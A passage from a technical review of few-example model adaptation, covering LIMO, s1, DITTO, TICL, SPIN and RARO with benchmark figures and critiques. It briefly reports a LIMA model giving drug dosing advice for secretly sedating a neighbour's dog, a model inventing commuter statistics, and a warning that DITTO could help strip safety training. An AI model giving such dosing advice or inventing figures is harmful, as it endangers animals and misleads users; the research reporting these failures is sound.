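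$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. On this definition, the hypothesis holds if many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. The researchers use the model itself to compress the examples, so a text $y$ adds about $-\log_2\pi(y\mid x)$ bits, and text to which the model assigns high probability adds very little. Seven emails of 200 tokens each, with a typical probability of 1/8 per token, would add about 4,200 bits.

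A program of nearly that size, 4,358 bits, raised the base model OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the group's three base models had scored above 30% before adaptation. A program the size of a small image file raised OLMo's score to 78.4%, and much larger programs did little better. But SmolLM3, a 3B base model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After the developers' own post-training, which included GSM8K problems, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference.

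These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence. A pretrained model can need very little information to become good at a task but far more to reach its best performance. The results don't show that a few examples are enough, because they measure only the length of the final program, and a compact change to the weights may have come from training on an entire dataset.

### LIMO and s1

In early 2025, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) extended the idea to difficult mathematics by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with worked solutions. The model's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. Training the same model on 114,000 examples from an OpenThoughts dataset raised its AIME accuracy to 50.2%, while training it on another set of 100,000 solutions lowered its accuracy from 16.5% to 6.5%.

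Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 questions and the same starting model. They measured a rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, and to 56.7% when they made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. (The two groups' figures for the untrained model differ by ten points, which shows how much the testing procedure matters.)

Both datasets contain reasoning written by models. Google's Gemini wrote all the reasoning for s1, and the updated version, s1.1, uses reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). People wrote some of the LIMO solutions, while DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen-based models wrote others. The researchers kept solutions with correct answers, then used rules and a language model to help choose the clearest and most carefully checked ones. Models also helped select the problems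 by showing which were too easy.

LIMO and s1 are largely distillation with very little data, and they depend on a capable teacher just as larger distilled datasets do. In one LIMO experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions to 500 past AIME problems, and a model trained on them scored 51.5% on the 2024 AIME. The best s1 result was slightly below the 60.0% scored by the Gemini model that supplied its reasoning.

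The teacher's solutions did not all have to be correct. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the s1 solutions, but Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the rejected ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. They think the model already had the ability and that training "just activates it". The Countdown experiment also used wrong solutions that showed good reasoning habits, but there they prepared a model for reinforcement learning, which s1 did not use.

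More examples of reasoning usually help, though studies disagree. Muennighoff and colleagues got 53.3% on the AIME with their full pool of 59,000 examples and 50.0% with the selected 1,000, a difference of one problem out of 30. Given their margin of error, the larger set could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) found that 15,000 examples did clearly worse than 1,000 from the same source. But *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports steady improvement up to 500,000 examples, even when they were chosen at random, and *OpenThoughts* also found a strong relation between the amount of data and the results. On longer computer tasks, where a model must act over many steps, Raoof and colleagues raised an 8B model's score on a software repair test from 26.3% to 39.7% by increasing the number of examples from about 32,000 to 100,000. A thousand well-chosen examples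 can evidently produce much of the gain, but seldom all of it.

### The same examples on an older model

Ye and colleagues tested whether their method depends on what the model can already do. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same design and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the LIMO examples.

| Model after training on LIMO | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
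| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 10.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% | 94.8% |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even on a test with only 30 problems. Ye and colleagues attribute it to better pretraining, since the newer model had seen more and better mathematics and computer code. But both models were already instruction-tuned, and the newer one may also have had better training at that stage. The table shows that the same few examples can lead to excellent results with one model and poor results with another of the same size, but it compares only final scores, so it doesn't show how much each model gained.

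Memorised test problems could have helped the newer model, as they may have in the experiments with random rewards. But they can't fully explain its performance, because the project's online repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists a score of 44.6% on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5 was released.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) supports the same conclusion with two base models from different families. InternLM2.5-20B, which started at 53.7% on MATH-500, improved only slightly at mathematics after fine-tuning on solutions to Countdown, a number game. The researchers contrast it with the smaller but stronger Qwen3-14B, which started at 77.8%. They infer that a model needs suitable knowledge before it can apply a way of reasoning learned from the game to other problems.

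However, a low starting score does not always mean that a model lacks ability. In the same study, fine-tuning on reasoning examples raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 3.9% to 38.0%. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, the model scored 1.3% before fine-tuning. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model must usually have failed to answer in the required format. On the AIME, where format was not the only obstacle, its score stayed near zero even after fine-tuning.

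Weaker models can even benefit more than stronger ones when the examples are in the prompt. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), worked solutions clearly improved the reasoning of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, while Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B did best without them. The latter two had probably already learned to reason step by step, so the examples added nothing. So learning from a few examples works best when a model has the skills to use them but does not yet do what they show.

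Raghavendra and colleagues found that better base models outperformed weaker ones at every amount of data, and that larger models often gained more from additional examples. LIMA found that training a 7B model was less stable with 1,000 examples than with at least 2,000. With human examples, no other model has to supply good answers, but the model being trained still needs general ability.

### What a small sample leaves out

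A small set of examples covers few of the situations a model will encounter. If one request in 100 is of a certain kind, a random set of 1,000 examples will almost certainly include some, but a random set of seven will include none 93% of the time. The model must then infer what the person would have wanted for those requests from the other examples or from pretraining.

The LIMA data had two such gaps. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to just 6 of 10 plainly malicious ones. When a user asked how to secretly sedate a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a drug and gave dosing guidelines. The data also contained no conversations of more than one exchange, and the model went wrong within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. Adding 30 dialogues cut the failures from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46. So few dialogues could hardly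 have taught conversation from nothing, which supports the group's hypothesis, but someone first had to notice that they were missing.

The choice of examples matters more when there are fewer of them. Muennighoff and colleagues' model solved 15 of 30 AIME problems when fine-tuned on their selected 1,000 questions, 11 with a random 1,000 and 8 with a set chosen only for variety of subject. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example in the URIAL prompt, and the best one raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. However, they chose that example using the same test, and the benefit was less consistent on another test.

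Fine-tuning on a small set also risks overfitting, in which a model learns the particular examples too closely and does worse on anything else. The usual safeguard is to stop training when the model begins to assign lower probabilities to good answers held back from training. This did not work for LIMA, because ChatGPT rated the model's own answers more highly as training continued, even though those probabilities fell. The researchers had to choose the stopping point by hand, using 50 separate requests. Overfitting may be less of a danger than expected, since Zhao and colleagues found that repeated training on as few as three examples did not harm a model's general conversation. But their test would not have detected a model that reused the same phrases in every email.

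Someone with only seven emails to offer can't easily spare any for such a check, and the seven may be unrepresentative. If the person jokes in 30% of their emails, there is an 8% chance that none of the seven contains a joke and a 13% chance that at least four do. So about one time in five, the examples would depict someone who never jokes or who jokes in most emails, and further training on them would reinforce the mistake.

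## DITTO: preference training from fewer than ten demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on a few of a person's emails shows a model how that person writes, but not which of its own writing patterns to avoid. DITTO (Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization) adds that information. Shaikh and colleagues have the model answer the same requests, treat every draft as worse than the person's email, and train the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

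The labels rest on the assumption that, on average, people like their own writing at least as much as text from any other source. Each label depends only on who wrote the text, so nobody has to judge the drafts, whereas in RLAIF a poor judge can mislabel pairs. The assumption is even safer with a weak model, whose drafts are less likely to be as good as the person's writing.

The model may learn little even from a correctly labelled pair. If the draft is incoherent, the model can learn to prefer the person's email without learning anything about its style, and DPO gives a pair little weight once the model clearly ranks the email above the draft. The most useful drafts are close to the person's style but differ from it in some way. DITTO gets closer drafts by fine-tuning the model before it writes any, and by collecting new drafts as the model improves.

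### The algorithm

DITTO begins with a short run of supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. In the benchmark experiments, Shaikh and colleagues stopped this run when the training loss reached about 1.00, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% per token, to keep the model from memorising the texts. The resulting model, $\pi_0$, also serves as the fixed reference model for DPO.

The model then writes ten drafts for each request in the demonstrations. After ten DPO updates, the updated model writes ten more for each, and the process continues for four rounds. DITTO assumes that the person's texts are the best and that each round's drafts are at least as good as those of the round before:

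$$\text{demonstrations}\ \succeq\ \text{round 4}\ \succeq\ \text{round 3}\ \succeq\ \text{round 2}\ \succeq\ \text{round 1}.$$

Each training batch mixes three kinds of pair from this ranking. The last column shows how many different pairs exist in the final round for an author with seven demonstrations.

| Winner | Loser | Share of batch | Available pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Draft from the current round | 70% | 70 |
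| Demonstration | Draft from an earlier round | 20% | 210 |
| Draft from a later round | Draft from an earlier round | 10% | 4,200 |

Seven requests with ten drafts each over four rounds give 280 drafts, and each forms a pair with the demonstration for the same request. Pairing drafts from different rounds gives another 4,200 pairs, since there are six ways to choose two of the four rounds and 100 ways to match their drafts for each of the seven requests. The benchmark runs used only about 960 pairs, in 40 updates of about 24 each, and fewer than 100 of these came from the 4,200. The data also contain less information than the pair counts imply, because the same seven human texts are the winners in all the pairs with a demonstration.

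DITTO keeps older drafts to prevent overfitting. A model trained only against its latest drafts would learn to avoid those particular texts and might return to earlier faults. Pairing drafts from different rounds penalizes the earliest drafts most and later ones less, so the model does not learn to avoid everything except the seven demonstrations. These are the only pairs in which the model's own text is the preferred one, and it only has to be better than an older draft. DITTO assumes that each round improves on the last, but this is not guaranteed.

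### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Shaikh and colleagues derive DITTO from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from demonstrations a reward that the demonstrator appears to maximise and trains a policy on it. The reward should rank the demonstrations above the policy's output, while the policy should earn as much of that reward as it can without moving too far from the reference model. Written as one problem, this is

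$$\min_r\ -\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D^{\pi}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi=\arg\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb E_{\pi'}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The data $\mathcal D^{\pi}$ include samples from the policy, so they change as it learns. Solving the problem directly would mean repeatedly fitting a reward, running reinforcement learning to completion and collecting new samples. The substitution used to derive DPO avoids this by removing the separate reward, which leaves the DPO loss on $\mathcal D^{\pi}$. DITTO is therefore DPO in which the model keeps generating new losing responses.

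The argument shows only that the person's writing is better than the model's on average. If someone writes an email in a hurry and the model produces an unusually good draft, DITTO still ranks the draft below the email. The researchers accept this because the approach has worked well in earlier studies. They also show that training on individual pairs reduces an upper bound on the loss from comparing averages.

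They further argue that DITTO can do better than the demonstrator, whereas supervised fine-tuning only imitates. Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained model, $\pi^*$ the ideal policy, $J(\pi^*)$ the ideal policy's reward minus its KL penalty, and $\bar r_E$ the average reward of the demonstrations. The trained model's average reward exceeds $\bar r_E$ if

$$J(\pi^*)-\bar r_E\ >\ \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

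Suppose the demonstrations have an average reward of 5.0, $J(\pi^*)$ is 5.2 and $\beta$ is 0.05. Suppose also that the trained model's divergence is 10 from the ideal policy and 8 from the reference model. The left side of the condition is then 0.2 and the right side is 0.1, so the condition holds, and the model's average reward is 5.1.

The proof of this result only rearranges the statement that the model's reward exceeds $\bar r_E$, so the condition is equivalent to the conclusion and gives no reason to expect it. The result also conflicts with the assumption behind the labels. If people's own writing earns the highest possible reward on average, no model can beat it on average, although a model could still beat a few demonstrations that happened to be poor. A model can surpass the person in general only if the person falls short of their own standards, perhaps through haste, and then some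 of DITTO's labels are wrong.

### Tests on twenty authors

The main experiments used texts by ten journalists and by ten students who had written emails and blog posts on controversial topics. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B Instruct on seven texts by each author and kept the rest for validation and testing. They used GPT-4 to judge which of two methods' outputs was closer to a real text by the author, presenting each pair in both orders.

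| Method | Students | Journalists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, request only | 27.3% | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4, request only | 31.9% | 19.4% | 25.6% |
| Mistral 7B, demonstrations in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral 7B, SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% | 65.3% |
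| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 77.1% |

SPIN also treats the model's own output as the losing side of each preference pair, but its developers designed it for thousands of demonstrations. DITTO's win rate was 20.2 points higher than SPIN's and about 12 points higher than supervised fine-tuning's. (Shaikh and colleagues give the SPIN margin as 9.3 points in one place, which does not match their results.) Each win rate averages comparisons with all six other methods, so DITTO's 77.1% includes easy wins over models that had seen none of the author's writing.

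DITTO did better on average than GPT-4, a much stronger model that saw the same seven texts in its prompt. If GPT-4 favours text that resembles its own, that bias would have worked against DITTO. But DITTO's lead was not statistically significant for the students. It was the best method for five of them, and GPT-4 with demonstrations was the best for three.

DITTO was also more consistent than supervised fine-tuning. Among the ten students, the win rate for fine-tuning ranged from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's ranged from 58% to 82%. Someone with seven emails to train on and no easy way to check the result might value this consistency more than DITTO's higher average.

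All these figures depend on GPT-4's ability to judge style. When the researchers tested this ability by asking GPT-4 to tell one student's text from another's on the same topic, it was right 82% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare methods over many texts, but GPT-4's judgments of individual texts would often be wrong.

### Sixteen people and their emails

The group also asked people to judge emails written for them. They recruited 16 participants on Twitter, many of them doctoral students with prompting experience. Each participant chose four email tasks and supplied two demonstrations for each of two tasks. For the other two tasks, the participant compared emails from five methods without knowing which method had produced each one. One method was GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had written and refined.

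| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, request only | 27.3% |

Each method was in 128 comparisons. DITTO won 88 of its comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning won 71. The researchers report that DITTO's lead over every other method was significant, though only 32 comparisons were directly between DITTO and supervised fine-tuning. Prompts that participants wrote themselves did slightly worse than prompts containing four demonstrations, which suggests that people find it easier to show their style than to describe it.

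The participant who wrote about *Tenet* later tested the methods on an email about a new recipe. DITTO produced a chatty message about lentil bolognese that included a doubt about the spelling and the phrase "a million ways to make it". The message was milder than the one about *Tenet* and opened conventionally, by hoping the friend was well. For the same request, GPT-4 with demonstrations in its prompt exaggerated the slang, calling a pasta dish "bomb-diggity" and "lip-smackingly DELISH".

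DITTO could also learn the purpose of an email. One participant had replaced GPT-4's general praise of a professor with a specific question about which faculty members were taking students. When prompted to write a different email about research opportunities, the model trained with DITTO included questions about which programmes were still accepting applications and when the deadlines were.

### Which parts of the method matter

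To find out what each part contributes, Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and repeated the comparison on the students' writing.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No pairs between rounds | 68.1% |
| No pairs with earlier drafts as losers to demonstrations | 63.6% |
| All drafts sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

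Keeping the reference model fixed mattered most. If the reference is updated each round, the KL penalty limits only how far the model moves from the previous round, so the model can drift a long way over several rounds. The researchers suspect that this leads to overfitting. Sampling new drafts as the model improved mattered second most, as one would expect if drafts become more useful as they get closer to the person's style.

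The 4,200 possible pairs between rounds added only two points, so the method gains little from its most plentiful data. These pairs assume that later drafts are better than earlier ones, which was probably not always true, since performance fell by 3.4% in the second round before it rose. Four rounds raised the win rate by 31.5% in relative terms compared with one round, but more than six made the results worse.

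Writing ten drafts per demonstration instead of two raised the win rate by 21% in relative terms and made the results more even across authors. More demonstrations also helped, but with diminishing returns. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5%, three by nearly 12% and seven by about 15%. DITTO's advantage over prompting tended to be larger when an author's texts were similar to one another, with a correlation of 0.42. Someone who writes differently to friends and to employers might therefore do better with a separate model for each.

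### Four demonstrations against 500 preferences

Instead of writing demonstrations, a person could mark which of two drafts sounds better. To compare the methods, one DITTO author wrote four emails, two announcing an ice cream outing for a research group and two cancelling a seminar. The author then chose the better draft in each of 500 pairs written by Mistral 7B Instruct, and the researchers trained the model on these choices with DPO.

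The 500 choices brought the model no closer to DITTO's results with the four emails, apparently because none of the drafts resembled the author's writing. The results improved when the drafts came from a copy of Mistral already fine-tuned on the four emails, but 500 choices were still not enough to match DITTO. At fifteen seconds a pair, ranking 500 pairs would take about two hours, and most people could write four short emails in much less time.

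Shaikh and colleagues call the result "especially damning" for methods that rely on samples from the starting model, including Constitutional AI. That claim is too strong, because the experiment involved one person, who had helped to develop DITTO, and each version of the trained model was compared with DITTO only 20 times. Also, an assistant that already answers politely will often produce an acceptable refusal when sampled, whereas Mistral would hardly ever write about "EYE SCREAM" unprompted. The experiment is better evidence that preference training needs drafts that somewhat resemble the wanted text, as coverage theory would predict.

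### What the model must already be able to do

DITTO supports the modest claim that a method can work even when the model doesn't already perform well at the task. Mistral's win rate was only 22.7% before it saw any demonstrations, and it did not have to produce or recognise a good example of an author's style. People wrote all the demonstrations in the tests on 20 authors, so no stronger model supplied the answers either.

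The user study is less clear-cut because GPT-4 suggested tasks and offered a draft for each demonstration, though participants could edit or ignore the drafts. On average, the edits amounted to 43% of the text, so many demonstrations probably kept much of GPT-4's writing. Participants still decided what to keep, but the results do not show how well DITTO works when people write without a draft. According to *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), critics have raised a similar objection to an earlier study in which people only edited summaries, although making people write from scratch would probably discourage them.

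Mistral 7B Instruct could also write fluent English, understand requests and respond to them before DITTO began. Because instruction training gives a model a strong style of its own, the researchers wondered whether it might be a handicap and tried the base version of Mistral. The base model won 9.4% of its comparisons with DITTO when it had demonstrations in its prompt, and 10.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that a model cannot learn both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person from so few examples.

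That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly because the group did not train the base model with DITTO. They compared DITTO on an instruction-tuned model with simpler methods on a base model, so the gap reflects differences in both model and method. Lin and colleagues had found that three carefully written examples were enough for a base model to answer requests quite well. Perhaps base Mistral failed because seven texts in one person's voice are poor examples of how to answer a request.

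Shaikh and colleagues also did not test other sizes or families of model. A result from a much smaller setting suggests that size could matter. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model on 131 sonnets and then trained it with DPO on pairs built from sonnets. The best version improved by only 0.28 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the real text. Using 325 pairs from 65 prompts, with several rejected continuations for each prompt, brought no improvement. The researchers infer that preference training needs a sufficiently capable model and enough data. They did not use DITTO, but their experiment is closer to a test of DITTO on a weak model than anything in the original study.

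The advantage of preference training over supervised fine-tuning may also depend on the model family. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of preferred and discouraged behaviour in 22 Arab countries. Its main tests compare other methods, and DITTO appears only in a side experiment on learning from little data. When the new data was combined with an earlier set, supervised fine-tuning raised the Arabic score of Jais, a model built for Arabic, from 3.54 to 4.43 out of 5, more than either preference method did. On Qwen2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 3.98 to 3.57, while one of the preference methods raised it to 4.47. DITTO's 12-point lead on a single Mistral model might therefore be larger, smaller or absent on another model.

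### Choosing the losing text

If the losing draft only has to be worse than the winning one, there are many ways to choose it. DITTO uses whatever the current model writes. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) describes CoPE, which samples several responses from a generic model and keeps the one that the user seems least likely to have written. This makes a wrong label unlikely, but the response it keeps may differ from the user's writing in uninteresting ways.

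Text by other people may work better as the losing examples than text written by a model. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models to write book reviews like those of particular Amazon customers. With ordinary DPO, other customers' real reviews worked better as the losers than model-written ones on all three measures of overlap with the customer's own text. The single-word overlap score, for example, was 0.360 instead of 0.332. With CoPE, real reviews did better on one measure and worse on the other two.

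A plausible reason is that every pair with a model-written loser also contrasts human writing with machine writing, so a model can learn to sound less like a machine without learning to sound like a particular person. Two human reviews differ in fewer general ways, so more of the difference between them may be personal. Measures of word overlap cannot settle this, because they partly reflect the reviews' subject matter. Other people's writing would be harder to obtain for private emails than for reviews, whereas a model can always write another draft.

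### Forgetting and the use of adapters

Training on one person's emails can damage a model's other abilities. After DITTO, models often refused to write programs and replied "I have no idea how to write code." In a test of one student's model, the share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 31% to 13%.

The remedy is possible because the models were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that can be switched off. For each new request, the original model uses the demonstrations to predict whether the specialised version would suit the task. Its predictions were correct every time in the programming test, so the score returned to 31%.

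However, a programming problem is easy to tell from a personal email. Deciding whether to use the adapter would be harder for a request that needs both the person's voice and another skill, such as an email that explains a piece of code. Using the adapter might weaken the explanation, while leaving it out would lose the style. DITTO also needs a separate adapter for every person, and training one took about 15 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 2 minutes for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers warn that DITTO's ease of use could also help people remove a model's safety training.

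### Demonstrations without training

Hyundong Cho, one of DITTO's authors, later helped develop a version that does not change the model's weights. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put a person's texts in the prompt and ask the model to do one of the same tasks without seeing what the person wrote for it. The model then compares its draft with the person's text and explains how the style differs. Unless the model judges that the draft already matches, they add the draft and the explanation to the prompt as an example of what to avoid. After repeated passes through the tasks, they keep the prompt that works best on held-out texts.

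They tested this method, TICL, on the datasets Shaikh and colleagues had used. GPT-4o acted as judge and was given five of the author's texts. The table shows how often each method beat DITTO and how often it beat the author's own text. A win rate of 50% against the author would mean the judge could not tell the two apart.

| Method | Against DITTO, students | Against DITTO, journalists | Against the author, students | Against the author, journalists |
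|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, demonstrations in the prompt | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, demonstrations in the prompt | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

These results are much less favourable to DITTO than the original ones. Claude 3 Sonnet, given only the demonstrations in its prompt, beat DITTO easily. DITTO's articles beat the journalists' own only one time in ten, so there is no sign here that the model surpassed its demonstrators. In the original study, DITTO did better than GPT-4 prompted with demonstrations, particularly on news, but here GPT-4o prompted with demonstrations won more than three quarters of its comparisons on news.

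Several differences could explain the reversal. The prompted models were newer, and the prompt listed stylistic features to copy. Cho and colleagues also included only authors whom the judge could identify reliably, and told the judge to penalise odd or repetitive text. Mistral sometimes produced such text after fine-tuning, so the researchers discarded its faulty outputs and sampled again, which should have helped DITTO. On news, Claude beat DITTO 54% of the time without being shown any of the author's work. The researchers suspect that Claude had been trained on the articles, so the results for students are more reliable.

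TICL depends much more on the model's ability than DITTO does. It worked poorly on Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4o mini because the models kept writing in the style of the examples marked as bad. A model must understand a long prompt well to use TICL's corrections, while DITTO got useful results from the same Mistral model by changing its weights. Prompting may be the better choice for someone with access to a strong model, and DITTO's lower dependence on ability matters most when only a small model is available.

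In TICL, corrections apparently work best when they concern errors that the model itself tends to make, much as DITTO works better with fresh drafts than with a fixed set. When GPT-4o used the prompt that Claude had developed, with Claude's faulty drafts and explanations, its win rate against the students fell from 31.0% to 18.3%, lower than with demonstrations alone. Replacing only the explanations with ones by the other model made no significant difference.

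### How well models imitate ordinary writers

Win rates show which method is better, but not whether any of them is good enough. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the writing of 400 ordinary people. Each model received five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, which it had to write in that person's style. A separate program, trained on human writing, then compared the result with the real text and predicted whether the same person had written both.

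When the models had the five examples, the program accepted about 96% of their imitated emails and at least 94% of their news articles, but only 50–66% of their forum posts and 17–21% of their blog posts. The high figures overstate how well the models copied style, since four of them still passed about 85% of the time on emails and 93% on news without any examples. The summary told them what to write about, and the program evidently treats similar content as a sign of the same author. A commercial detector of machine-written text also recognised most of the imitations, though it may be better at detecting some companies' models than others.

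More examples hardly helped. Wang and colleagues varied the number from two to ten and saw little change, and *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that performance peaked at five excerpts in tests with up to 20. Choosing examples on a similar topic to the new text made the imitations worse. For emails, a second program ranked the imitated author among its five most likely candidates 69% of the time with random examples and 36% with examples on a similar topic. Varied examples probably make it easier to see what stays the same when the subject changes. These experiments used only prompting, so they don't show whether training would also stop improving after so few examples.

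Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, measured how much of an apparent style match comes from content. They had Qwen3 4B write abstracts of scientific papers in the style of particular researchers, and a program guessed which of 203 researchers had written each one. The program named the right researcher for 53.2% of real abstracts and 49.8% of abstracts from a model fine-tuned to imitate the researcher from three examples. It was also right 31.0% of the time when the model had only an outline of the paper and no information about the researcher, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The fine-tuned model's score therefore partly reflects the content of the abstracts, not just their style.

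Fine-tuning therefore added a recognisable style, but much less than the score suggests, and it made the abstracts less fluent. Popp and colleagues got a better balance between style and fluency by training a separate network to read the three abstracts and produce an adapter, with no further training for a new author. The network could work from so few examples because it had first learned from a large amount of writing by many other authors.

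Fine-tuning can capture a person's manner without giving the model a reliable memory of what that person has said. *InterviewSim* (2026) trained a separate Qwen3 8B adapter for each of 100 people, using about 1,375 interview answers per person. The adapters scored 77.8% on personality similarity, compared with 74.8% for putting 100 answers in the prompt, but they also contradicted the person's real statements in 16.6% of answers, compared with 13.8%. An email assistant trained on seven messages would learn even fewer facts about the sender, so its prompt would still need to include the facts for each new email.

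## Adversarial and self-teaching methods that learn from demonstrations

DITTO makes many preference pairs from a few demonstrations by comparing them with the model's own drafts. Other methods also learn more from demonstrations than supervised fine-tuning does, but their developers tested them on far larger sets. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prefer demonstrated responses to its own. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) has one model both write answers and guess which of two answers came from an expert. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that sees a demonstration to teach a copy that doesn't.

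| Method | Demonstrations | Who wrote them | Ability the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 50,000 chat responses | OpenAI's models | Writing responses to compare with the demonstrations |
| RARO | 131,000 number puzzles, 103,000 mathematics answers or 40,000 poems | GPT-5 for the puzzles, poets for the poems | Learning to tell the expert's answers from its own |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | About 20,000 answers in its medical test | GPT-4o and GPT-5 for some of the other tests | Using an example in its prompt |

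### SPIN and its ceiling

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The model answers the same prompts and is trained to favour each demonstration over its own response. SPIN uses the DPO loss, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The reference model is $\pi_t$, the model at the start of round $t$, so it changes every round. DITTO did much worse when its reference model changed in this way, but overfitting is a smaller danger with SPIN's 50,000 demonstrations than with DITTO's seven.

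Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1% to 63.2%, whereas more supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset added less than one point. When asked how most commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model invented precise percentages, though the demonstration was a refusal to give current figures. After one round of SPIN, the model described the options without numbers.

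The first round added 2.7 points to the average and the second 1.3, and later gains shrank toward zero. The theory predicts this. If each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, and a language model can represent the result, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution from which the demonstrations come. Suppose $\lambda=2$ and the model favours a stiff email over a slangy one 100 times more strongly than the demonstrator does. After one round the excess is a factor of 10, after two about 3.2, and after three about 1.8. Once the model writes exactly as the demonstrator does, its responses and the demonstrations come from the same distribution, and comparing them can teach it nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on the model's performance.

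The ceiling depends on the demonstrator's ability and not on the model's initial ability, which contradicts the strong claim for self-generated data. However, the experiment tests this less well than the paper's title suggests. The paper describes its demonstrations as human, but they come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models. SPIN was therefore a form of distillation here, and its ceiling was the ability of those models. SPIN also needs plenty of data. In the DITTO tests, with seven texts per author, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

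### RARO: finding the expert's answer

Many demonstrations contain an answer without the reasoning behind it. A model that reasons before it answers could reach the same answer in a vast number of ways, and calculating the answer's total probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them. Cai and colleagues avoid this calculation with RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), which learns a reward from the demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

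One model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with the expert's, reasoning about the pair before it either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. GRPO trains the model in both roles at once.

For number puzzles and mathematics, the critic earns 1 if it picks the expert's answer, 0.55 if it declares a tie and 0 if it picks the policy's answer. It should therefore declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

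RARO's critic can start out poor and learn, because the training program records which answer came from the expert and can always check the critic's verdict against it. In the self-rewarding methods, nobody knows the right verdict, so a judge's mistakes go uncorrected.

#### The Countdown test

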